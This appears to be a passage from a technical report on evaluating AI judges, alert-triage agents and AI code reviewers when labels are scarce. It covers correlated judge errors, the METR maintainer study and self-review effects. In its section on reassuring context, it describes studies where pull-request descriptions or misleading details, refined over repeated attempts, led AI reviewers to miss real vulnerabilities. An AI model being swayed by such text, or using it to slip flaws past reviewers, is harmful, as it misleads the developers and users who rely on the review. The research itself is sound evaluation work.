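where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Independence predicted that the majority vote would be right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time, almost exactly the same as the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

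Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Dawid-Skene and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap. But the "right" answer was whatever most annotators chose, and the sample deliberately included items on which they were split. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable answers that most annotators didn't choose.

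Newer models' errors are also correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate at choosing the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the average correlation across six leading models. However, the adjustment measured difficulty by how weaker models had performed, so it may miss what makes an item hard for strong ones.

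Hossain and colleagues also tested the six judges on code, where they were equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges. This estimate is rough because the majority was wrong on only 12 items.

The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. Adding five weaker models to the six strong ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Choosing judges only for their independence could therefore produce a less accurate panel.

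### Choosing what people should check

Agreement can still help an evaluator decide where to spend human effort. Sorting ALERT-BENCH's alerts by the votes of the five approaches gives:

| Votes | Alerts | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All escalate | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Split | 310 | 167 | 54% |
| All dismiss | 905 | 26 | 2.9% |

If analysts examined every alert that at least one approach escalated, they would check 342 alerts (27%) and find 88% of the attacks, compared with 60% for Direct-Prompt. AIDA alone did better, catching 97% of the attacks while sending analysts only 18% of the alerts.

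Evaluators can rank items by how evenly the votes are split, and inspect the most contested ones first. One such measure is vote entropy:

−v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v)

where v is the share of judges who vote yes. It is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out, it is 0 whether the unanimous panel is right or wrong, so the 26 attacks that every approach missed would be at the bottom of the list.

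The remedy is to also check a random sample of the unanimous cases. If analysts examined 200 of the 905 alerts that every approach dismissed, they would expect to find about six attacks. Scaling up by 905/200 gives an estimate of about 26 missed attacks, plus or minus roughly 18. The estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't assume independence, and it is much better than capture-recapture's estimate of five.

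The same design works for review comments. Engineers could check every comment that the AI judges disagree about and a random sample of those they agree on. Hossain and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 representative items to measure each judge's accuracy and the correlation between the judges' errors, then measuring again whenever the judges or the task change.

Capture-recapture can also help a team decide whether to continue a review. If the reported bugs are real and the reviewers were looking for the same kinds of problem, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because reviewers usually miss the same subtle bugs. The team then has a good reason to keep looking if the estimate is that four bugs remain, but only a weak reason to stop if it is zero.

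## Whether results on checkable tasks predict results on review

An AI system that triages alerts well, or writes code that passes its tests, might also review code well. These tasks are convenient proxies because they already have an answer key. How well their results predict the quality of a system's reviews depends on how much the tasks have in common with review.

### What has to match

Five conditions matter, and alert triage differs from code review on all of them:

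| Condition | Alert triage | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Similar skill | Work out what caused a recorded event | Notice problems in a change and judge whether they matter |
| Access to evidence | Logs of what happened | The change and perhaps the rest of the project, but not how the code will behave over the coming years |
| Base rate | 18% in ALERT-BENCH, far lower in practice | Depends on what counts as a case |
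| Cost of errors | A missed attack may continue unseen | A missed bug may still turn up in tests, while false alarms teach developers to ignore the tool |
| Meaning of the label | The alert came from an attack | A competent reviewer would want a change |

A triage system is given a suspicious event to explain, whereas a code reviewer has to find what is suspicious in several hundred lines. Judging static analysis warnings falls between the two, because it concerns code but a tool has already flagged the line.

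A triage score also depends on how the model is used. The AIDA design of Tsegai and colleagues outscored five other approaches that used the same model, GPT-4.1, and it reached an F1 of 0.952 even with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with open weights. AIDA's score is therefore weak evidence about a code reviewer that uses GPT-4.1 in some other way. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), which measures AI review with hidden tests, likewise treats its result as a property of one workflow.

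*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a finding from VerifyBench, a test of how well models judge answers, that AI judges lose 5 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when they can't see the reference answer. If an evaluator validates a judge with the reference answer in its prompt, the measured accuracy won't carry over to review comments that have no reference answer.

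The harm that errors cause determines how sure a system should be before it reports something. AIDA requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, which suits a security team. A code reviewer that followed the same rule would post many doubtful comments.

### The same system at two base rates

Suppose a system reports 90% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other cases. For every 1,000 cases:

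| Base rate | Real problems reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 162 of 180 | 82 of 820 | 66% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate π, the general formula is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

To keep its precision at 66% when the base rate is 1%, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to below 0.5%.

An evaluator who knows r and f can use the formula to predict precision at a new base rate if r and f stay the same, but they may not. For example, ALERT-BENCH contains no harmless web errors, so a system's false-alarm rate could be much lower there than on a network with a faulty link checker.

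For code review, π depends on what counts as a case. Suppose a pull request adds 200 lines across five files, and two of the files contain one faulty line each. The base rate is 1% if each line is a case and 40% if each file is. A reviewer that judged each line with the rates above would flag about 20 sound lines along with the two faulty ones. But real reviewers don't give a verdict on every line, so nobody can measure f without first choosing a unit.

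### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that judging the same code by a project's tests and by its maintainers' review can give different results. It used SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench. An AI agent succeeds at a SWE-bench task if its code passes the project's tests, and METR asked whether the projects' maintainers would also accept the code.

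METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The published counts imply that 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each pull request or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

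The conditions weren't fully realistic. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them the code had passed its tests. It also asked them not to reject a pull request for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents.

For a baseline, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and approved 68% of them. METR divides each model's merge rate by this figure, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 34/68, or 50%. The test results need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

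After this normalisation, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after normalisation.

In these figures, every patch that failed the tests counts as one the maintainers would reject. That seems reasonable, since a check of the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

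The normalisation corrects for good patches that the maintainers rejected, but not for bad ones that they accepted. It is the formula for correcting a judge, (q − b)/(a − b), with b, the share of bad patches accepted, set to zero. The maintainers would have merged about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, which METR's method converts to 58%. If they accept one bad patch in ten, the corrected share is (0.39 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 50%, and the gap grows to about 29 points.

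The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Even if the other figures were exact, the gap could be anywhere from 16 to 29 points. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty.

The agents had no chance to revise their work. A human author normally revises a patch after review, and the merged human patches had presumably been through that process. METR acknowledges this and doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge. It also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainers thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores. The agents' patches therefore often needed more than minor changes, although feedback might have fixed larger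 problems too.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, these differences may reflect how strict individual maintainers were.

The two standards also ranked the models differently. METR estimated the length of task, in the time a person would need, at which each model's success rate fell to 50%. GPT-5's estimate was 39 minutes when the tests decided success, second only to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50 minutes. When the maintainers decided, GPT-5's estimate fell to 2 minutes, level with the oldest model in the study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell to 8. These estimates are rough because few of the tasks were very short or very long. But METR also reports that GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models, a difference that tests wouldn't detect.

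Some patches were rejected for reasons other than quality. They passed the tests but didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests were too weak. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so correct code failed, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Results on a checkable task may therefore fail to predict results on review because the task's labels are wrong.

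METR's study looked at how people judge code written by AI. It didn't test any AI reviewers, so it bears on them indirectly. But it suggests that an AI reviewer would need to do more than predict test results, since one that approved every patch that passed its tests would have disagreed with these maintainers about 60% of the time.

The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since then. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, study co-author Joel Becker argues that AI is improving so fast that even large gaps close quickly.

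### Do good programmers make good reviewers?

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, claims that scores on writing code do not predict the ability to review it. (This is a different Kumar from the lead author of *Bigger Isn't Always Better*.) The benchmark has 350 pull requests and uses human reviewers' comments as reference findings. Eight models reviewed a sample of 100. When they saw only the change and a short summary, they found between 21% and 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised.

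Kumar contrasts this with the best models' scores of around 70% on SWE-bench Verified. But the two percentages measure different things, and scores on one test can predict scores on another even when there is a large gap between them. If every student in a class scores 40 points lower in physics than in maths, their maths results predict their physics results perfectly.

To test the claim, Kumar would need code-writing scores for the same eight models and a correlation between the two sets of scores. Kumar reports neither, and instead supports the claim with a 2013 study of what developers expect from code review, which predates these models by a decade.

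Even with the missing scores, eight models would be too few to settle the question. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and the top four models' review scores are too close to rank. The paper also concludes that AI review is far below the level of human experts, although no human reviewers took the test.

SWE-PRBench offers better data on one of the other conditions, access to evidence. Its results show that a model given more evidence won't necessarily use it well. All eight models did worse overall when Kumar added the surrounding code and information about tests to their prompts. On issues that depended on the surrounding code, adding that code lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.22 to 0.10.

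No published study appears to have scored the same models on both labelled alert triage and open-ended code review. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, testing 26 models on seven coding tasks. These included writing code, detecting security flaws in functions that experts had labelled, and writing review comments, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5.

In the published scores, review correlates at −0.25 with writing code and −0.26 with detecting flaws. Both correlations depend almost entirely on GPT-5, which scored highest on writing code and lowest on review. Without GPT-5, both are within 0.05 of zero, so the scores don't show that models that write better code are worse at review.

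A correlation near zero could still hide a strong relationship, because 24 of the 26 review scores lie between 29% and 32%. If most of the variation within that narrow range is noise, it will weaken any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If the true correlation were 0.8, and reliability were 0.9 for writing code and 0.2 for review, the observed correlation would be only 0.34. Gao and colleagues' data therefore don't show whether skill at writing code is related to skill at reviewing it.

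Other studies give some reason to expect that results on checkable tasks partly predict results on review. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) had models write tests to tell good solutions from bad ones. Among models without extended reasoning, those that were best at writing code were also best at writing these tests. Writing such tests is closer to review than writing code is, but every solution still had a checkable score.

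However, scores on even closely related tasks can be weakly correlated. *DevBench* (2026) compared nine models on several kinds of code writing in six programming languages. Scores on understanding what code is for had a correlation of 0.74 with scores on extending an existing pattern, but only 0.16 with scores on using software libraries.

Rankings can change even within code review. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison of planted bugs with real pull requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 came first on both, but Minimax M2.7 fell from second place to last, and the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.3. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because there were just five models and all of them scored below 0.07 on the real pull requests. But it doesn't support choosing a reviewer by its score on planted bugs.

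### Hiding the labels

An evaluator can test directly whether a label-free method deserves trust:

1. Choose a task that has labels and is as close to review as possible, such as judging static analysis warnings.
2. Hide the labels and any reference answers from everyone who takes part, including the AI judges.
3. Apply the label-free method exactly as planned for review, with the same judges, prompts and number of cases.
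4. Reveal the labels and compare the method's estimate with the truth.

Capture-recapture has already failed such a test on ALERT-BENCH, where it estimated about five missed attacks when there were 26. In a related check, GitHub tested whether an improvement on ReviewBench also appeared in production.

Methods for ranking models have done better. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) took models three at a time and had each one evaluate the other two to identify the worst of the three. Repeating this produced rankings close to the true ones on summarisation, multiple-choice and dialogue tasks.

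Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, have a group of models write questions, answer them and grade each other's answers. Their method gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel and to questions that separate the models. If s is the score that judge j gives model m on question i, the model's overall score is proportional to

Σᵢ dᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ sₘᵢⱼ

where wⱼ depends on how well judge j agrees with the panel, and dᵢ on how much the models' scores vary on question i.

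On tasks with right answers, the method's ranking of 13 models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order. That is roughly the correlation if one model is ranked four places too high and the four it overtook each drop one place. This is accurate enough for choosing a shortlist, but even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is right 90% of the time or 50%. The weights also assume that agreement with the panel indicates accuracy, but in code review it may only indicate shared taste.

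Forecasting allows the same kind of test, because the outcomes are eventually known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that models whose forecasts were logically consistent also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. An evaluator could therefore use consistency to compare forecasters before the outcomes are known. In code review, however, no comparable outcome ever settles whether the threads in the shop's payment function were a good idea.

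Tests on checkable tasks can show where a method fails. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check whether labels were valid. The models unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid labels, but also 26% of the invalid ones. A team that treated unanimous approval as proof of validity would have let those errors through.

### Using the error as a guide

Suppose a label-free method overestimates precision by ten points on static analysis warnings. It is tempting to subtract ten points from its estimate for review comments, but the error can differ between the two tasks. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out what happens when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one set of cases and uses them to correct its scores on another. The corrected estimate is wrong by

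B = [θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

where θ is the true share of valid cases in the new set. The judge accepts a share s₀ of valid cases and rejects a share t₀ of invalid ones in the original set, and s and t are the same shares in the new set.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct warnings about code and rejects 90% of false ones. On review comments, it still rejects 90% of the invalid ones but accepts only 70% of the valid ones, perhaps because many of them depend on other files. If 60% of the comments are valid, then

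B = [0.6 × (0.7 − 0.9) + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.9)] / 0.8 = −0.15

and the corrected estimate is 45% instead of 60%.

Real judges can change by more than this. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three judges assessed records of AI agents using websites. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18–48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but a judge validated on short code changes could well have the same problem with long ones.

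Errors like these can also reverse a ranking if they affect one system more than another, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparing models more fragile than scoring a single one. In a partly simulated test with four AI agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a correction that used the same error rates for every agent was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's results instead, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

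Training a classifier on labels doesn't avoid the problem either. *Circe* (2026) tested two classifiers that predict from a model's internal states whether its answer is correct. The classifiers scored between 46% and 58% on answers unlike those in their training data, using a measure where guessing gets 50%. Methods that used no labels did better, though this comparison covered only one fairly small model.

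The error on a labelled task is therefore a reasonable guide only to review comments for which the five conditions roughly match. Warnings about possible crashes are a usable proxy for the double charge in the shop's pull request, since someone can demonstrate either fault. They don't work for the complaints about the threads or the name "handle", because labels on crash warnings don't reflect anyone's taste in design.

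Ameur and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some cases have no labelled counterpart. Suppose 70% of a reviewer's comments resemble cases on the labelled task, and an estimated 60% of those are valid after a correction that holds for them. The other 30% concern design and naming, which the labelled task doesn't cover. The overall share of valid comments is then between 42% (0.7 × 0.6), if none of the design and naming comments are valid, and 72%, if all of them are. More labelled warnings would make the 60% more precise, but the range would stay 30 points wide until somebody assessed the design and naming comments.

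## Failure patterns found in triage and in review

Triage scores may be poor predictors of code review quality, but triage and review systems could still fail for the same reasons. Tsegai and colleagues recorded every search and verdict in 6,235 alert investigations (five approaches on 1,247 alerts each), and these records show how the systems missed attacks. The evidence from code review is less complete, and some of it comes from experiments with other aims.

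### Treating an empty search as proof of safety

An AI system that triages alerts has to choose what to search the logs for, and some of its searches find nothing. Suppose it looks for other activity from a suspicious address but searches the wrong hour. The empty result says nothing about the right hour, yet the systems usually went on to dismiss the alert. The table shows the share of attack alerts that three of the approaches dismissed:

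| Approach | No search found any records | At least one search found records |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |

ReAct's percentages correspond to 69 of 70 attacks and 47 of 155. Across all five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that found no records.

Dismissing an alert after finding no records was usually right, because most alerts are benign, but it was no safer than dismissing one at random. The approaches dismissed 937 benign alerts and 211 attacks this way, so 18.4% of these dismissals were wrong, compared with an attack rate of 18.0% in the whole sample. When at least one search had found something, the published figures imply that about 9% of dismissals were wrong.

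More searching did not fix this. ReAct can make more searches than Direct-Prompt, but it ended up with no records on 70 attacks, compared with 55 for Direct-Prompt. On the 120 attacks where both found records, they did about equally well: ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt 85.

These figures are correlations, and some attacks may leave few traces, which would make them hard both to search for and to recognise. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by rerunning investigations that had found records, this time with the search tool set to return nothing.

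The closest equivalent in code review is a reviewer that sees only the changed lines. In the online shop's pull request, sending the payment request twice is harmless if the payment service ignores repeated requests for the same order, but the code that determines this may be in another file. A reviewer that can't open that file might assume that repeated requests are ignored and miss a bug, or assume that they aren't and raise a false alarm.

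Trębacz and colleagues compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the change with one that could also read the whole repository and run code. The second reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The first still made many important comments, but a lot of its other comments were wrong. Missing context therefore led this reviewer to comment too much as well as miss issues, whereas in triage, empty searches were associated with staying silent too often. Because the second reviewer could both read the repository and run code, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading the repository. More context doesn't always help, since Kumar's eight models did worse when their prompts included the surrounding code.

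A reviewer that cannot search also differs from one that searches and finds nothing. A closer match would be a reviewer that searches for other uses of the payment function, finds none because another file calls it under a different name, and concludes that the change can't break anything else. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how their reviewer's conclusions depended on what its searches found. The reviewers that Pereira and colleagues built for CR-Bench-v2 had no search tools.

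Teams can guard against the problem without waiting for that evidence. When Elastic compares AI models on security tasks, it caps a plausible answer at 6 points out of 10 if the model skipped required tool calls. Similarly, a team could give a reviewer no credit for claiming that nothing else uses a function if the log contains no suitable search. A person would still have to judge whether a search that found nothing had looked in the right place.

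### Investigating less before closing a case

Dismissing an alert should take more work than escalating it, because a single log entry can reveal an attack, but ruling one out means checking several places where it might have left traces. Tsegai and colleagues found no consistent difference. Depending on the approach, the systems made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

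Counting only the searches that found records, four of the five approaches had less to go on when they dismissed an alert:

| Approach | Successful searches before dismissing | Successful searches before escalating |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Self-Refine | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 1.68 | 2.55 |
| Self-Consistency (three investigations) | 2.84 | 3.66 |

ReAct, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification could have found more before they closed a case. With the same search tools and alerts, AIDA averaged 2.78 successful searches before dismissing an alert, compared with 1.93 before escalating one. This is evidence against the explanation that harmless events leave fewer related records.

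In code review, the closest equivalent of a dismissal is a review that ends without comments. OpenAI's reviewer leaves no comments on 64% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many files it opened or how much code it ran in those reviews, so we can't tell whether it checked those pull requests less carefully.

The comparison is also less clear-cut in review than in triage. A reviewer that complains about the name "handle" but misses the double charge has commented on one part of the code and silently passed the rest. To measure effort fairly, an evaluator would need to check how thoroughly the reviewer examined each changed file, including those without comments.

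OpenAI prefers missing some bugs to raising false alarms, but this policy only covers when to post a comment, so a reviewer can still search thoroughly. It could spend an hour testing whether the shop charges customers twice, then comment only if it finds good evidence.

The instructions in CR-Bench-v2 come closer to setting a higher standard for reporting no issues. The single-pass reviewer may return an empty list if it finds no issues, while the reviewer that revises its work may do so only if it is "absolutely certain" that there are no bugs. But every pull request in the test contains a known bug, so the benchmark can't show whether this stricter instruction would lead to needless comments on clean code.

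### Second thoughts about an alert

The two triage approaches with a self-review step, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, both did worse after the review than before it. Some of these counts follow from the published F1 scores:

| | Self-Refine, before | Self-Refine, after | Chain-of-Verification, before | Chain-of-Verification, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught (of 225) | 116 | 110 | 121 | 67 |
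| False alarms | 8 | 65 | 16 | 69 |
| F1 | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.669 | 0.371 |

Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's changes, the review found no new records, so the model mostly reinterpreted information it already had.

Despite these totals, Self-Refine's review was about twice as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one. Before the review, Self-Refine had 1,130 right verdicts and 117 wrong ones. The review changed about 7% of the right verdicts and 14% of the wrong ones. It still did more harm than good because there were nearly ten times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

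In general, let a be the accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong verdicts that the review repairs, and b the share of right verdicts that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = r × (1 − a) − b × a

Self-Refine starts at 90.6% accuracy, corrects 13.7% of the wrong answers and breaks 7.0% of the right ones. The net change is 0.137 × 0.094 − 0.070 × 0.906, a loss of about 5 percentage points. To break even at that starting accuracy, the correction rate (r) has to be 9.7 times the breakage rate (b). A self-review step that would help a weak system can therefore harm a strong one.

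### Why revising helped in code review

Pereira and colleagues found the opposite. Their revising reviewer uses a method called Reflexion, in which the model gets its own comments back, along with the code change, and has to produce a better review. These are averages over three judges:

| Model | Detection rate, single pass | Detection rate, revised | Usefulness rate, single pass | Usefulness rate, revised |
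|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |

Detection rose for every model under every judge. The gain was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but in none of the three involving GPT-5.2. Judged usefulness also rose in all 12 comparisons, and the gain was significant in 7 of them.

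The way the benchmark scores detection could explain some of this. A wrong comment never lowers the detection rate, and each extra comment is another chance to mention the known bug. The instructions for revising also tell the model to put finding missed bugs first and to keep any comment it is unsure about. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because in triage both approaches caught fewer attacks after self-review, and that measure ignores false alarms too.

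The rise in usefulness suggests that the revised reviews did not just contain more noise, but the judges never saw the code. The revising instructions also ask for more specific comments and suggested fixes, which can make a wrong comment sound more convincing. The number of bad comments can also grow while their share shrinks. If a reviewer goes from 500 comments with 14% noise to 1,000 with 10%, developers have 100 bad comments to read instead of 70.

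*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same benchmark, reached the opposite conclusion, that pushing a reviewer to find more bugs, as Reflexion does, increases noise. It measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the number of useful comments divided by the number of noise comments. If U is the usefulness rate, that ratio equals U/(1 − U), so the two measures always rise and fall together. The change of measure therefore doesn't explain why the later version reached a different conclusion.

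The tasks also differ in what a second look can change. A triage system gives one verdict per alert and can only keep or reverse it, while a code reviewer can add a comment and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.2's single-pass reviews found about 50 of the 174 known bugs, so a second look could add far more correct findings than it could remove, and the instructions discourage it from deleting anything. In the formula above, a is low and b is close to zero, which is when self-review should help most.

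Differences between the models may matter too. The triage approaches all used GPT-4.1, while the review experiment used four other models. Revision helped even GPT-OSS 20B, the weakest of the four, so it doesn't seem to require a particularly capable model. Running Self-Refine on the same alerts with GPT-5.2 would directly test whether the choice of model matters.

Finally, Tsegai and colleagues compared verdicts from the same investigation before and after the review, whereas Pereira and colleagues compared two separate reviewers. The reviewer that revises its work also starts with more detailed instructions, including a list of bug types to look for, so some of its advantage may come from a better first draft. Scoring that draft separately would show how much the revision added.

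The results of self-review clearly differ between the two studies, probably in large part because changing a verdict is a different task from extending a list. A team using self-review should save the output from before and after it, then count the errors it fixed and introduced.

### Reassuring words around the code

A pull request usually comes with a description, an author's name and the results of automatic checks. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this context changes a model's verdict when the code stays the same.

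They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts, and asked whether each was safe. Each kind of context had a reassuring version and an alarming one. For example, the prompt might say that a principal security engineer or a new junior developer had written the code. The table shows how many percentage points higher recall was with the alarming version:

| What the prompt mentioned | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
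|---|---|---|---|
| Author: security expert or junior developer | −4.4 | −0.7 | +3.8 |
| Consequences: delays from false alarms or a security breach | +21.5 | +13.6 | +19.9 |
| Earlier automated analysis: "safe" or "vulnerable" | −9.3 | +28.1 | +4.3 |

The statement about consequences had the most consistent effect. Averaged over all eight models, mentioning the benefits of avoiding false alarms reduced recall by 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. Warning about a breach barely changed recall, perhaps because a request to look for vulnerabilities already implies that missing one is serious.

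The author's reputation affected the five open-weight models much more, with an average gap of 18 points. Claude's gap was almost zero because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. It caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was a junior developer and 15 others only when the author was an expert.

The alarming context did not make the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Across all models and types of context, the false alarm rate changed almost exactly as much as recall did. Shahriar and colleagues also examined nine vulnerabilities that GPT-5.2 flagged only when the prompt named an expert author. Scoring by yes/no labels would count all nine as successes, but the model identified the real flaw in two, was partly right about two more, and was clearly wrong about the other five.

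These effects may be smaller in ordinary code review. Half the functions in the set were vulnerable, so the models' precision of 0.49 to 0.55 was close to what guessing would achieve. Models that can't tell much from the code may rely more on the context. The models also judged single functions without the rest of the project and had to explain each verdict in ten words or fewer.

It is sometimes reasonable for a model to respond to context. If it is told in the prompt that false alarms do serious harm, it should report fewer doubtful problems. OpenAI lets projects adjust its reviewer in much this way, with guidelines that range from reporting only critical issues to sharing as many findings as possible. It becomes a problem when someone submitting a pull request can make the same adjustment through the description, because the reviewer is supposed to check that person's work.

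Other experiments have produced different results on how much an author's text can influence a review. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading pull-request details, refined over repeated attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers. Cruder attempts sometimes backfired by making the reviewer suspicious. The paper also cites a 100-sample experiment by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models. The two studies used different kinds of text, so both results could be right.

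There is less evidence on triage. One of Elastic's test questions asks whether "noise" on a computer is a real threat or a false positive, to see whether the model still investigates properly. Elastic's account of the method doesn't report results for this question separately. The question is also vaguer than the others about alerts, so a lower score wouldn't show that the mention of a false positive caused it. A better test would attach a note such as "the security team has seen this before" to a random half of ALERT-BENCH's alerts and compare the verdicts.

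### Reviewing code from the same model

If the model that writes and reviews code at OpenAI is wrong about how payment requests work, it may write code that charges a customer twice and then miss the bug in review. Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the risk should be at least as great when a model reviews its own code.

Trębacz and colleagues tested this on problems in OpenAI's own code, some of it written by Codex and some by people. An earlier AI reviewer had reported the problems, and people had confirmed them. The researchers gave a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, different reasoning budgets and measured how many of the known problems it found.

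The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But at every budget it found more of them in human-written code than in code from Codex, and a tighter budget reduced its performance more on the Codex code.

This is what we would expect if the model overlooks its own mistakes, but the bugs in Codex's code may be subtler and harder for any reviewer to find. The two sets may also contain different kinds of bug.

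How the researchers chose the problems could also hide part of the effect, because the list includes only problems that the earlier reviewer found. If both reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes, those mistakes aren't on the list. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the test can't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real.

To isolate the effect, an evaluator would need two models that each review code from both. Let R(A,B) be model A's recall on bugs in code that model B wrote. The effect of reviewing one's own code is then

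[R(A,A) − R(A,B)] − [R(B,A) − R(B,B)]

Suppose model A finds 50% of the bugs in its own code and 65% of those in model B's, a gap of −15 points. If B also finds 50% in A's code and 65% in its own, it has the same gap, so the difference between the two gaps is zero and A's bugs are simply harder to find. If B finds 65% in both, the difference is −15 points, which suggests that the models are worse at reviewing their own code.

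Triage has no direct counterpart to a model reviewing its own code, because a model doesn't normally write the events in the logs. The closest comparison is a model that checks its own verdict, as in Self-Refine. But that model has its earlier reasoning in its context, while a code reviewer can be given only the finished code.

### A separate challenger and judge

AIDA is an attempt to avoid the problems in the triage records by splitting the work between several roles. Three of them use a language model:

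1. The Strategist chooses what to search for, with up to five searches per round, and then commits to a proposed verdict. Ordinary software runs the searches and records empty results separately from failed ones.
2. The Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence against the verdict and for important gaps.
3. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge. It either decides or asks for more evidence, for up to three rounds in total.

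In one example, the Strategist wanted to escalate an alert because an email account had seven logins in three minutes. The Adversary pointed out that all the logins had succeeded and had come from one internal address, which is what happens when an email program keeps reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

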